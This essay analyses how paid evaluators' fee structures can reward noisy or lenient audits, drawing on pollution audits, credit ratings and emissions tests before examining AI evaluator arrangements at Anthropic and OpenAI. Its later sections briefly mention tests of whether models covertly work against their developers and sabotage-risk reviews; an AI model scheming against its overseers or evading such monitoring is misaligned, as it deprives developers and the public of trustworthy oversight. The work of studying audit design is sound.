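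The evaluator must also know the threshold. Robertson extends the prosecutor example by giving the judge an extra loss for convicting an innocent person. The judge then convicts only if she is more than two-thirds confident of guilt, which cuts the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve from 60 percent to under 45 percent. Robertson shows that the prosecutor's advantage depends on knowing precisely how much the judge dislikes convicting an innocent person.

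Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the evaluator doesn't know whether the regulator demands 90 or 99 percent confidence that it is safe. A test aimed at 90 percent passes 56 percent of models, but a strict regulator would reject those passes. A test aimed at 99 percent passes 50.5 percent and satisfies either regulator. The evaluator should choose the laxer test only if it is at least 91 percent sure that the regulator is lenient. Uncertainty about the regulator's standard therefore pushes the evaluator towards accuracy, though it may be bad for developers in other ways.

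### Both kinds of fee now reward noise

A release threshold gives the evaluator a reason to add noise even if it charges only for testing, which was not the case in the asset market. With a noisy test, the evaluator can charge just under 0.526V for testing and nothing for disclosure, or nothing for testing and just under V for disclosing a pass. Both contracts earn it just under 0.526V on average, whereas an accurate test would earn 0.5V under either.

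This is because a developer below the threshold gains nothing by staying silent, whatever the audience believes. In the asset market, a silent owner could still sell at the average price if buyers believed that no test had been run, and noise made such an owner less tempted to test in secret. The developer is instead buying a chance of release, and will pay more in advance for a better chance. A ban on disclosure fees would not remove this incentive. Neither would the clause in the FRONTIER Act that forbids developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the audit's results, because a flat fee agreed beforehand complies with it.

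The argument also no longer relies on one of the original result's more doubtful assumptions, that the evaluator is cautious. Below the threshold, the evaluator can guarantee itself practically the most it could ever earn, so an optimistic evaluator and a pessimistic one would design the same test.

Bargaining power matters less too. In the asset market, the owner and the evaluator divide a fixed sum, and noise gives the evaluator a bigger share. Here, noise increases the sum because more models reach the market. A developer with enough bargaining power to push the fee down to the evaluator's costs would still want the noisy test and would keep the proceeds. It would choose that test even in secret, provided the report shows which test produced the score. DeMarzo and colleagues' finding that a seller who picks the test prefers an accurate one doesn't apply here.

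A rival evaluator also wouldn't win business by offering more accuracy. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is safe prefers the test the model is most likely to pass. A developer that is sure its model is safe will pass either test, so it has no reason to pay extra for the more accurate one.

### Who pays for the mistakes?

To measure the harm from noise, suppose that releasing a safe model gives the public a benefit of 1 and releasing an unsafe one does harm of 19. A regulator that weighs these correctly will set its threshold for release at 95 percent confidence that the model is safe, where expected benefit equals expected harm.

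With an accurate test, the regulator releases the 19 safe models out of 38, and the public gains 19. With the most profitable test, the regulator also releases one unsafe model, which causes a loss of 19 and cancels that gain. The public is then no better off than if the regulator had banned all 38 models, while the evaluator earns about 5 percent more than it would with the accurate test.

This makes the choice of threshold important. The FRONTIER Act treats mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to a break-even standard. If the regulator instead demanded 99 percent confidence that a model was safe, the most profitable test would pass one unsafe model for every 99 safe ones, and the public would gain 80 out of a possible 99. But the regulator would have to reject a model it was 97 percent confident was safe, even though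 releasing it would do more good than harm on average. A developer with a product ready to launch would object strongly.

A check by the regulator itself may not make the public safer if the evaluator expects it. Suppose the regulator follows each audit with a quick test that clears every safe model and catches half of the unsafe ones. In the example, the evaluator can then pass two unsafe models instead of one. The test catches one of them on average, so the remaining group is again 95 percent safe and the public is no better off. A check that the evaluator did not foresee would help.

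The outcome is worse if the person who sets the threshold ignores harm to outsiders. Suppose a customer gains 1 from using a safe model and loses 4 from using an unsafe one, while outsiders lose another 15 from the unsafe one. The customer breaks even at 80 percent confidence that the model is safe, but the threshold should be 95 percent when everyone's losses are counted.

Suppose there are eight models, half of them safe. An evaluator that aims at the customer's threshold passes the four safe models and one unsafe one. The customer gains 4 and loses 4, and outsiders lose 15. Without an audit, the customer would have used none of the models and nobody would have been harmed. So an honest audit that its reader understands perfectly can still leave the public worse off than no audit. This can't happen in the asset market, where nobody outside the sale has anything at stake.

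These figures leave out what the developer and the evaluator earn, and real harms are much harder to quantify. But customers have a reason to set a lower standard for release than the public would, since a pathogen or a cyberattack mostly harms people who never bought the model.

### What if the audience is already confident?

An established developer may start above the threshold. Suppose nine models in ten are safe and the audience demands only 80 percent confidence. If nobody expects an audit, the audience stays 90 percent confident when the developer discloses nothing, and the developer earns V without paying for a test. A secret test can't raise that payoff, so the developer won't buy one. This equilibrium exists for every test and every positive fee whenever m is at least q, so the evaluator's revenue guarantee is zero.

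If a government intervenes only on evidence of danger, developers can release their models by default, and a voluntary audit can only hurt them. The evaluator hopes for another equilibrium, in which the audience expects an audit and treats its absence as a failure. The White House commitments may help create that expectation.

A law could also block every model that lacks a report but let the evaluator choose the test. With an accurate test, nine models in ten pass and the evaluator can charge up to 0.9V. With a test that reveals nothing, every model keeps its score of 90 percent and passes, so the evaluator can charge up to V. The law guarantees the evaluator a customer and, unless it also sets a minimum standard of accuracy, gives it a reason to choose a test that reveals nothing. Lizzeri's blank certificate, which is bought by sellers who know their own quality, is just as uninformative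 but follows from a different argument.

### Would the asset-market test work here?

An evaluator that reused the exponential test from the asset market would do badly with a strict audience. When a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the chance that it scores 0.95 or more is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent, compared with 50 percent under an accurate test. The exponential test would clear only about 19 percent of the safe models and 0.5 percent of the unsafe ones.

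The exponential test spreads out its scores so that an owner will pay to disclose each of them. A buyer will pay something for an asset that scores 0.7, but a regulator that demands 0.95 will fail it. The table compares the tests at several thresholds. All the figures are new calculations, and the last column applies the two-value test from Ali and colleagues' paper.

| Chance the model is safe | Release threshold | Models cleared, accurate test | Models cleared, most profitable test | Unsafe models cleared by that test | Models cleared, asset-market test |
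|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 50% | 62.5% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 50% | 52.6% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 90% | 94.7% | 47% | 39% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 90% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 9.5% |

The third row is the most worrying for established developers. When the audience starts out 90 percent confident that a model is safe, the evaluator can pass almost half of the unsafe models and still meet a threshold as high as 95 percent.

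The two kinds of noise also cause different harms. At a strict threshold, the asset-market test would keep most safe models off the market, and developers would not tolerate that for long. The test designed for the threshold lets every safe model through, so developers have no reason to complain about it.

### One report, several readers

Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need reliable evidence about AI systems, but these groups don't all use it in the same way. A regulator may have a single threshold. Investors, like the buyers of an asset, adjust the price they will pay as their confidence changes. An insurer might do both, raising its premium as the risk grows and refusing cover beyond some point. If thousands of customers have evenly spread thresholds, their total demand changes gradually with their confidence, as a price does, so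 the asset-market analysis applies again, including the special role of the disclosure fee.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a case with several readers is easy to analyse if they all see the same public result, or if each reader gets a separate message and cares only about its own decision.

Suppose half of all models are safe. Customers demand 80 percent confidence that a model is safe, an insurer demands 95 percent, and the approval of each is worth 1 to the developer. A single public report aimed at the customers would pass 62.5 percent of models but never satisfy the insurer, so it would be worth 0.625 on average. A report aimed at the insurer would pass only 52.6 percent but satisfy both, so it would be worth 1.05 on average. The evaluator chooses the stricter test, and customers get stronger evidence than they demanded. The evaluator would make the same choice as long as the insurer's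 approval was worth at least 19 percent as much as the customers'.

With two private reports, the evaluator could tailor each to its reader and raise the total to 1.15, but the share of unsafe models that reach customers would rise from 5 percent to 25 percent. Customers are therefore safer when they see the same report as the strictest reader whose approval the developer values. Separate reports would benefit the evaluator less if customers could learn whether the insurer had agreed to cover the model.

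The calculation is similar for staged release. Sexton proposes letting trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first. If early access requires 80 percent confidence and full release requires 99 percent, the evaluator will still aim for 99 percent unless early access alone is worth more than about four-fifths as much as full release.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method doesn't extend easily to private reports when readers respond to one another, for example if an insurer waits for the regulator or a hospital waits for other hospitals. Readers can also want opposite things. A finding that a model can break into corporate networks would alarm a regulator, but it might impress an investor or a cybersecurity firm.

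Rival developers read published audits too, and a detailed account of how a model's safeguards work could save them months of research. Suppose publishing the full report would cost the developer a fifth of V in lost advantage, while publishing only a pass would cost a fiftieth. At even odds and a threshold of 95 percent, the evaluator can charge at most 0.42V on average for the full report and 0.52V for the pass alone. The developer and the evaluator would both pay to keep the published version short, even if the test behind it were perfectly accurate.

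A short public report is therefore weak evidence that the test was noisy. Brundage and colleagues recommend redacted summaries for outsiders and full reports for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they would have to justify each redaction and send the government an unredacted copy. An official could compare the two versions to see whether the evaluator had measured more than the developer published.

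## How have paid certifiers behaved in other industries?

To tell noise from inflation, a researcher needs both the certifier's report and an independent measurement of the same thing. Studies of paid certifiers seldom have both, but a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, does.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, on *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an audit every year. In the part of the system they studied, each factory chose and paid a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator.

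Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, despite its strict rules. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

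The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 under the old rules as a control group and made four changes for the other 233, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were called back-checks.
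- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some control factories, where auditors had no reason to expect it. About 56 percent of these back-checks were within the legal limit, but the share auditors had reported as compliant was 29 percentage points higher. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, about a third of the readings they passed were actually over it.

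The audits were least informative for airborne particles, where a pass gave almost no information about whether a factory met the limit. Auditors reported that 93 percent of the control factories met it, while the back-checks found that only 41 percent did. So at most 44 percent of the factories that passed actually met the limit.

The audit reports were biased in the factories' favor, and they also hid differences between factories. For particles, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Some very clean factories also received readings in this range, perhaps because properly documenting a very low reading would have cost more. A regulator who knew the average bias could not correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every reading, because a reading just under the limit might come from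 a clean factory or a filthy one.

To a reader who allows for the bias, reports like these are much like the results of a noisy test. But the auditor in Ali and colleagues' model sells the right to disclose a good result, and these auditors could not, because factories had to file their reports. They were saving themselves work and keeping clients who wanted to pass, and a flat testing fee does not remove that incentive.

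The reforms made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less common, a drop of 23 percentage points. They also cut the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70 percent. Some false reporting continued, though. At factories under the reformed audits, 39 percent of auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one. Incompetence therefore doesn't explain the old system's results, since these firms could report more accurately when the system changed.

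About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the control factories, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty control factories account for part of this difference, and reducing the influence of the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

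The regulator's enforcement practices explain that pattern. When its own inspectors found a factory less than 50 percent over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. Honest audits changed factories' behavior mainly where a bad result was likely to have serious consequences. An AI developer that expects nobody to act on a bad report would similarly have little reason to fix the model.

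Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell which mattered most. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so something else might have caused part of the jump. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

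Some factories also appear to have concealed results by not filing audit reports. Around three in ten submitted no report in a typical year of the experiment, often claiming that the rule did not apply to them. The regulator could not easily tell an exempt factory from one that was concealing its results. In the control group, the dirtiest factories appeared to be the ones that tended not to file.

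In a companion paper from the same year, the researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in this market. They also warned that two years is a short test, and that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

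When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. The increase lowered an issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain the rise, since it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

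S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality, according to Jiang and colleagues. They concluded that a conflict of interest had inflated the ratings.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same change more favourably. A company that has a contract with an agency may share more private information with it. After the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. S&P may therefore have raised its ratings partly because it had learned favourable information about the companies.

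The two findings are compatible, because ratings can become more generous and more precise at the same time. Companies with weaker credit may have had the most to gain from explaining themselves to an agency, which would fit both findings. But if ratings became more informative after the seller began to pay, that is the opposite of what we would expect if paid agencies simply added noise on purpose. Neither study isolates the effect of a fee that depends on publication, so this is weak evidence against Ali and colleagues' more specific claim.

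More recent evidence also suggests that certifiers are lenient toward the companies that pay them. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charges issuers and one that charges investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

Ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research in which participants who produced ratings for a paying investor were biased by that investor's position in the company. The bias was smaller when the company's investors were more sophisticated. An AI evaluator paid by a large customer could face similar pressure if the customer had already committed to a model.

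### A third rating agency

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and S&P. In industries where Fitch's market share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the yields investors demanded and worse at predicting defaults.

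This comes closer to evidence of noise than the 1974 study, because a uniform rise in ratings would not have had those effects. If an agency raised every bond by one grade, investors could still rank the bonds as well as before. But selective favours would also make ratings less informative. Suppose a strong bond deserves an 8 and a weak one a 5, and the agency gives both an 8 to keep the weaker client. Because of that one inflated grade, investors can no longer tell the bonds apart.

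Ratings could also have become less informative because competition cut agencies' profits and they spent less on analysis. The study therefore shows that competition coincided with less informative ratings, but it can't show that any agency chose to make them less informative.

### Preliminary ratings and the fee for publication

Credit ratings also provide the closest real-world match to a disclosure fee. The practice is best documented for securities backed by subprime mortgages, the riskier home loans whose defaults helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2008), a bank or other "arranger" sent a rating agency data on a pool of loans and a plan for dividing the income from them. The agency analysed the plan, a committee voted on the ratings, and the agency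 usually told the arranger the outcome privately. The agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes collected a "breakup fee" if it did not.

In Ali and colleagues' terms, the breakup fee is a testing fee, and the rest of the full price is a disclosure fee. If an agency charges $100,000 for a rating that it issues and $20,000 for one that the arranger abandons, the testing fee is $20,000 and the disclosure fee is $80,000. If there is no breakup fee, the whole price is a disclosure fee.

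Investors also had trouble interpreting a missing rating, as the model assumes. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Disclosure* (2009) noted that investors did not learn whether an issuer had sought a preliminary rating, or had obtained a final one and not used it. Ali and colleagues mention that around 30 percent of the municipal bonds issued between March 1977 and December 1980 had no rating from either Moody's or S&P, so a missing rating was not conclusive.

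The main difference from the model is that an arranger could change the asset after hearing the preliminary result. Arrangers divided each pool of loans into slices called tranches, and the junior tranches absorbed losses first. The SEC gives the example of an agency that expects 40 percent of the loans to default in a severe downturn and half the money owed on them to be recovered. The pool would lose 20 percent of its value, so the senior tranche would need junior tranches worth at least 20 percent of the pool beneath it to earn the top rating, AAA. If the arranger had proposed only 18 percent, it could accept a lower rating or move another 2 percent of the pool into the junior tranches.

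Arrangers wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because it paid the lowest interest, so they had a reason to give it just enough protection to qualify. The result resembles the most profitable safety audit for a fixed release threshold, under which a model that passes is only just safe enough. But the arrangers produced the borderline cases by adjusting the product, so the rating agency did not have to add noise to its test. A developer that received preliminary audit results could likewise adjust an AI model until it barely passed.

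Many of the ratings proved far too high. By February 2008, Moody's had downgraded 54 percent of the subprime tranches it had rated in 2006. Those backed by first mortgages had fallen an average of six notches on the rating scale. This looks more like inflation than honest noise, which should make some ratings too low as well as others too high. But the errors were not independent, because all the ratings depended on house prices. A method that was right on average over many decades could still have been wrong about almost every security in one crash.

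Griffin and Tang (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues also cite, offer more revealing evidence because they compare two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt securities, more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. The gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently had the expertise to be more precise, so the limits of the science are a poor excuse for the inaccurate ratings. But since the less accurate ratings tended to be the ones that later fell, the problem was again probably that they were too generous.

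In June 2008, the three largest rating agencies reached an agreement with New York's attorney general. According to Duflo and colleagues, it required agencies to collect payment for their ratings upfront, and the SEC noted that it also provided for some disclosure about preliminary ratings. If disclosure fees had been leading agencies to add noise deliberately, upfront payment should have made ratings more precise. But the market for new subprime securities had largely collapsed by then, so researchers had few new ratings to compare.

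### Car inspections and website seals

In New York State, private garages test the emissions of customers' cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Limits on what garages could charge made it harder to compete on price, so leniency became a way to attract business.

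This is inflation, because the state defines the test and a garage that passes a dirty car breaks the rules. Finding only false passes would not prove inflation, since the most profitable honest test for a fixed threshold also makes only that kind of error. But the honest evaluator in that example announces how many bad cases will pass, and no garage told the state that it would pass some dirty cars.

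Emissions testing at garages shows why it could be risky to add more AI evaluators while letting developers choose among them. A driver whose car fails can try another garage, and the state sees only the valid pass. The neighbours who breathe the fumes can't ask for a second test.

Website operators can buy seals that vouch for their privacy or business practices. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, checked certified sites against independent data on website safety. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a rival programme with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without one.

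A fee for the right to display a seal resembles a disclosure fee, but the TRUSTe result does not match Ali and colleagues' prediction. In their model, a passing score is always good news, so even buyers who fully understand the test will pay more for an asset that has one. A visitor who knew Edelman's findings would have trusted a site less after seeing a TRUSTe seal. Such a seal can be worth buying only if most visitors don't know what it means. Edelman attributed the problem to lax checking, which made the seals most attractive to sites that needed to look trustworthy.

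### Do audiences punish silence?

The economic theory requires buyers to become suspicious when a seller discloses nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

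If everyone reasons as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders reveal every number above 1, and receivers treat silence as a 1. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. Receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so their guesses after it were too high on average. Repeated feedback on their mistakes helped. Senders predicted these guesses fairly well, so it was sensible for them to stay silent.

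Professional investors seem to do better. Ali and colleagues cite several studies with evidence that bond markets account for issuers' ability to hide bad ratings and agencies' incentive to please them. Bond investors trade repeatedly and lose money when they are wrong, much like laboratory players who receive feedback.

A less suspicious audience makes it easier to hide bad results, but it also weakens the evaluator's incentive to add noise. For example, in a new calculation, the asset is again equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, but buyers infer nothing from silence and pay 0.5 when no score is disclosed. With an accurate test and a disclosure fee just under 0.5, the owner discloses every score of 1, and the evaluator earns almost 0.25.

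The noisy test with scores of 0, 3/4 and 1 now does worse. At the same fee, an owner with a score of 3/4 would keep only about 0.25 by disclosing it, so the owner stays silent and sells the asset for 0.5. Only the six assets in 18 that score 1 bring in a fee, and the evaluator earns about 0.167. If it cut the fee to just under 0.25, owners with a score of 3/4 would pay too, but its revenue would fall to about 0.139.

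In general, if buyers pay a fixed price x for an asset whose owner discloses no result, regardless of what they should infer from the silence, the evaluator earns the most from an accurate test with a disclosure fee just under 1 − x. Noise can't increase revenue because that price no longer depends on what buyers expect the owner to do. These buyers are still harmed, since they pay 0.5 for worthless assets whose owners have hidden the results. For unsophisticated buyers, suppressed audits are therefore a bigger danger than noisy ones.

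*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) studied how people respond to incomplete information about AI systems. Participants worked on three tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, over ten rounds. In each round they could make a decision alone or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. The study varied how many of the systems were poor and how much participants could see about them. Some participants saw nothing, others saw only each system's accuracy, and another group also saw the quality of its data, which affected how well the system would work on new cases.

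Without information, participants used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad. They learned only slightly from experience. Showing them the accuracy scores did not change how often they delegated, but it helped them avoid poor systems. This benefit was enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though the scores helped less when most systems were poor.

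Participants who saw both measures had more complete information and avoided the poor systems, but they still delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. They lost around 20 percent compared with delegating everything. A customer may therefore get much of an audit's practical benefit from an incomplete report, and an evaluator could find willing readers for one.

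The researchers decided what participants in the experiment could see. No developer had hidden a bad score, so participants had no reason to infer anything from a missing one. The experiment therefore does not show how people interpret a developer's silence. Erlei and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that food companies with healthier products tend to volunteer nutrition labels, while those with less healthy products often don't. If shoppers always assumed the worst about unlabelled products, more of those companies would have labelled theirs.

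### How strong is the evidence for deliberate noise?

The table sets out what each body of evidence can support.

| Market | Fee tied to publication? | Inflation | Hidden results | Deliberate noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat pollution audits (Duflo and colleagues) | No | Strong evidence | Some factories did not file | Detail lost, apparently to save work and please clients |
| Bond ratings in the 1970s (Jiang and colleagues) | Not established | Likely, but disputed | Not tested | Later work suggests greater accuracy |
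| Ratings after Fitch's growth (Becker and Milbourn) | Not isolated | Ratings rose | Possible | Less informative, but the cause is unclear |
| Subprime mortgage securities (SEC) | Typically yes | Strong signs | Issuers could leave ratings unused | Not established |
| Car emissions tests (Bennett and colleagues) | No | Strong evidence | Drivers could try another garage | No evidence |
| Website seals (Edelman) | Similar, through a fee for display | Misleading seals | Not tested | Lax checking is a simpler explanation |

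Certifiers were lenient in almost every row, under several kinds of fee and in both rich and poor countries. None of these studies documents a certifier that reported honestly, could have been more precise at little cost, and chose a less precise test to sell more disclosures. Judging by these studies, a client paying for an AI audit is more likely to get an undeserved pass than a score that is right on average but deliberately imprecise.

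The absence of documented cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because noise is harder to detect than leniency. Researchers could detect the New York garages' leniency by comparing pass rates. But a noisy test can have the same pass rate as an accurate one, as in the earlier example of ten models, so researchers could detect the noise only by learning which passes and failures were mistakes.

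Of these studies, only the one in Gujarat compared a certifier's reports with repeat measurements made soon afterwards at the same sites, and its auditors earned no disclosure fee. Credit rating agencies did earn such fees, but whether a bond defaults depends on luck and the economy as well as on its quality when rated. Nobody has yet repeated a certifier's tests in a market where the client pays mainly for publication. AI evaluation might allow such a study, because a second team can run new tests on the same version of a model if the developer gives it access.

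## Do AI evaluators' contracts and reports fit the prediction?

If AI evaluators behaved like the one in Ali and colleagues' model, their work would show four signs:

- The developer would owe part of the fee only if it published the result.
- The developer could bury a bad result, and outsiders would not learn that a test had taken place.
- The evaluator would report less precisely than it could at little extra cost.
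- Customers would treat a missing report as bad news.

Developers and evaluators have mostly published summaries of their terms rather than full contracts, and the summaries contain far more information about redaction than about money.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models has the fullest public record. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, so the first sign is absent, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data.

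METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. A composite benchmark index gave an estimate of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR published this wide range along with the choices that produced it, which an evaluator selling vague audits would have little reason to do.

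METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping rivals from using confidential details to speed up their own work. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

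According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. This fits the earlier calculation in which a developer pays to keep a report short because rivals will read it. The redactions left the public with a coarser report than METR could have written, but the developer made them, and METR earned nothing from them.

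A coarse statement can be true and still hide a lot. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the version that METR read privately, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. "Less than two" could mean 1.97 or 1.2, and the difference matters to a reader worried about a threshold at two. Outsiders learned of the discrepancy because METR had seen both versions and was free to mention it.

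METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that, as of mid-July, the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found its evidence inadequate. The staff survey it cited had too small a sample and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence. An evaluator that wanted to blur its results could have given only an overall pass. METR instead judged separately whether the model was safe and whether Anthropic had shown it, and told readers to prefer its original review to a softer version that anticipated Anthropic's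 corrections.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can influence them in other ways. It could decline individual requests for information, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny notes METR's own warning that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. These pressures would make an evaluator lenient, but they give it no incentive to make its audits noisy.

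A right to flag redactions also does not cover evidence that a developer leaves out from the start, so a report with no redactions can withhold more than a heavily redacted one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. The February 2026 report had no redactions, but it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not consider whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

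### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will spend four months testing whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

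Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This clause is narrower as written than Anthropic's redaction right, which covers any non-public information and so nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. The two may differ little in practice, because an unfavourable finding will usually rest on confidential evidence.

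OpenAI also lets Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no log of it, Apollo must leave it out of the report. Apollo can still write that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers will know that something is missing, but perhaps not what it is.

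Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with any staff OpenAI has not approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complaining that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. If Apollo's report is inconclusive, readers should keep in mind that OpenAI set these limits and Apollo objected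 to them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of who pays for what. For six weeks from early December, Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests without payment, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce will report which access it requested and what OpenAI declined. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so OpenAI's management cannot withhold those results from the committee.

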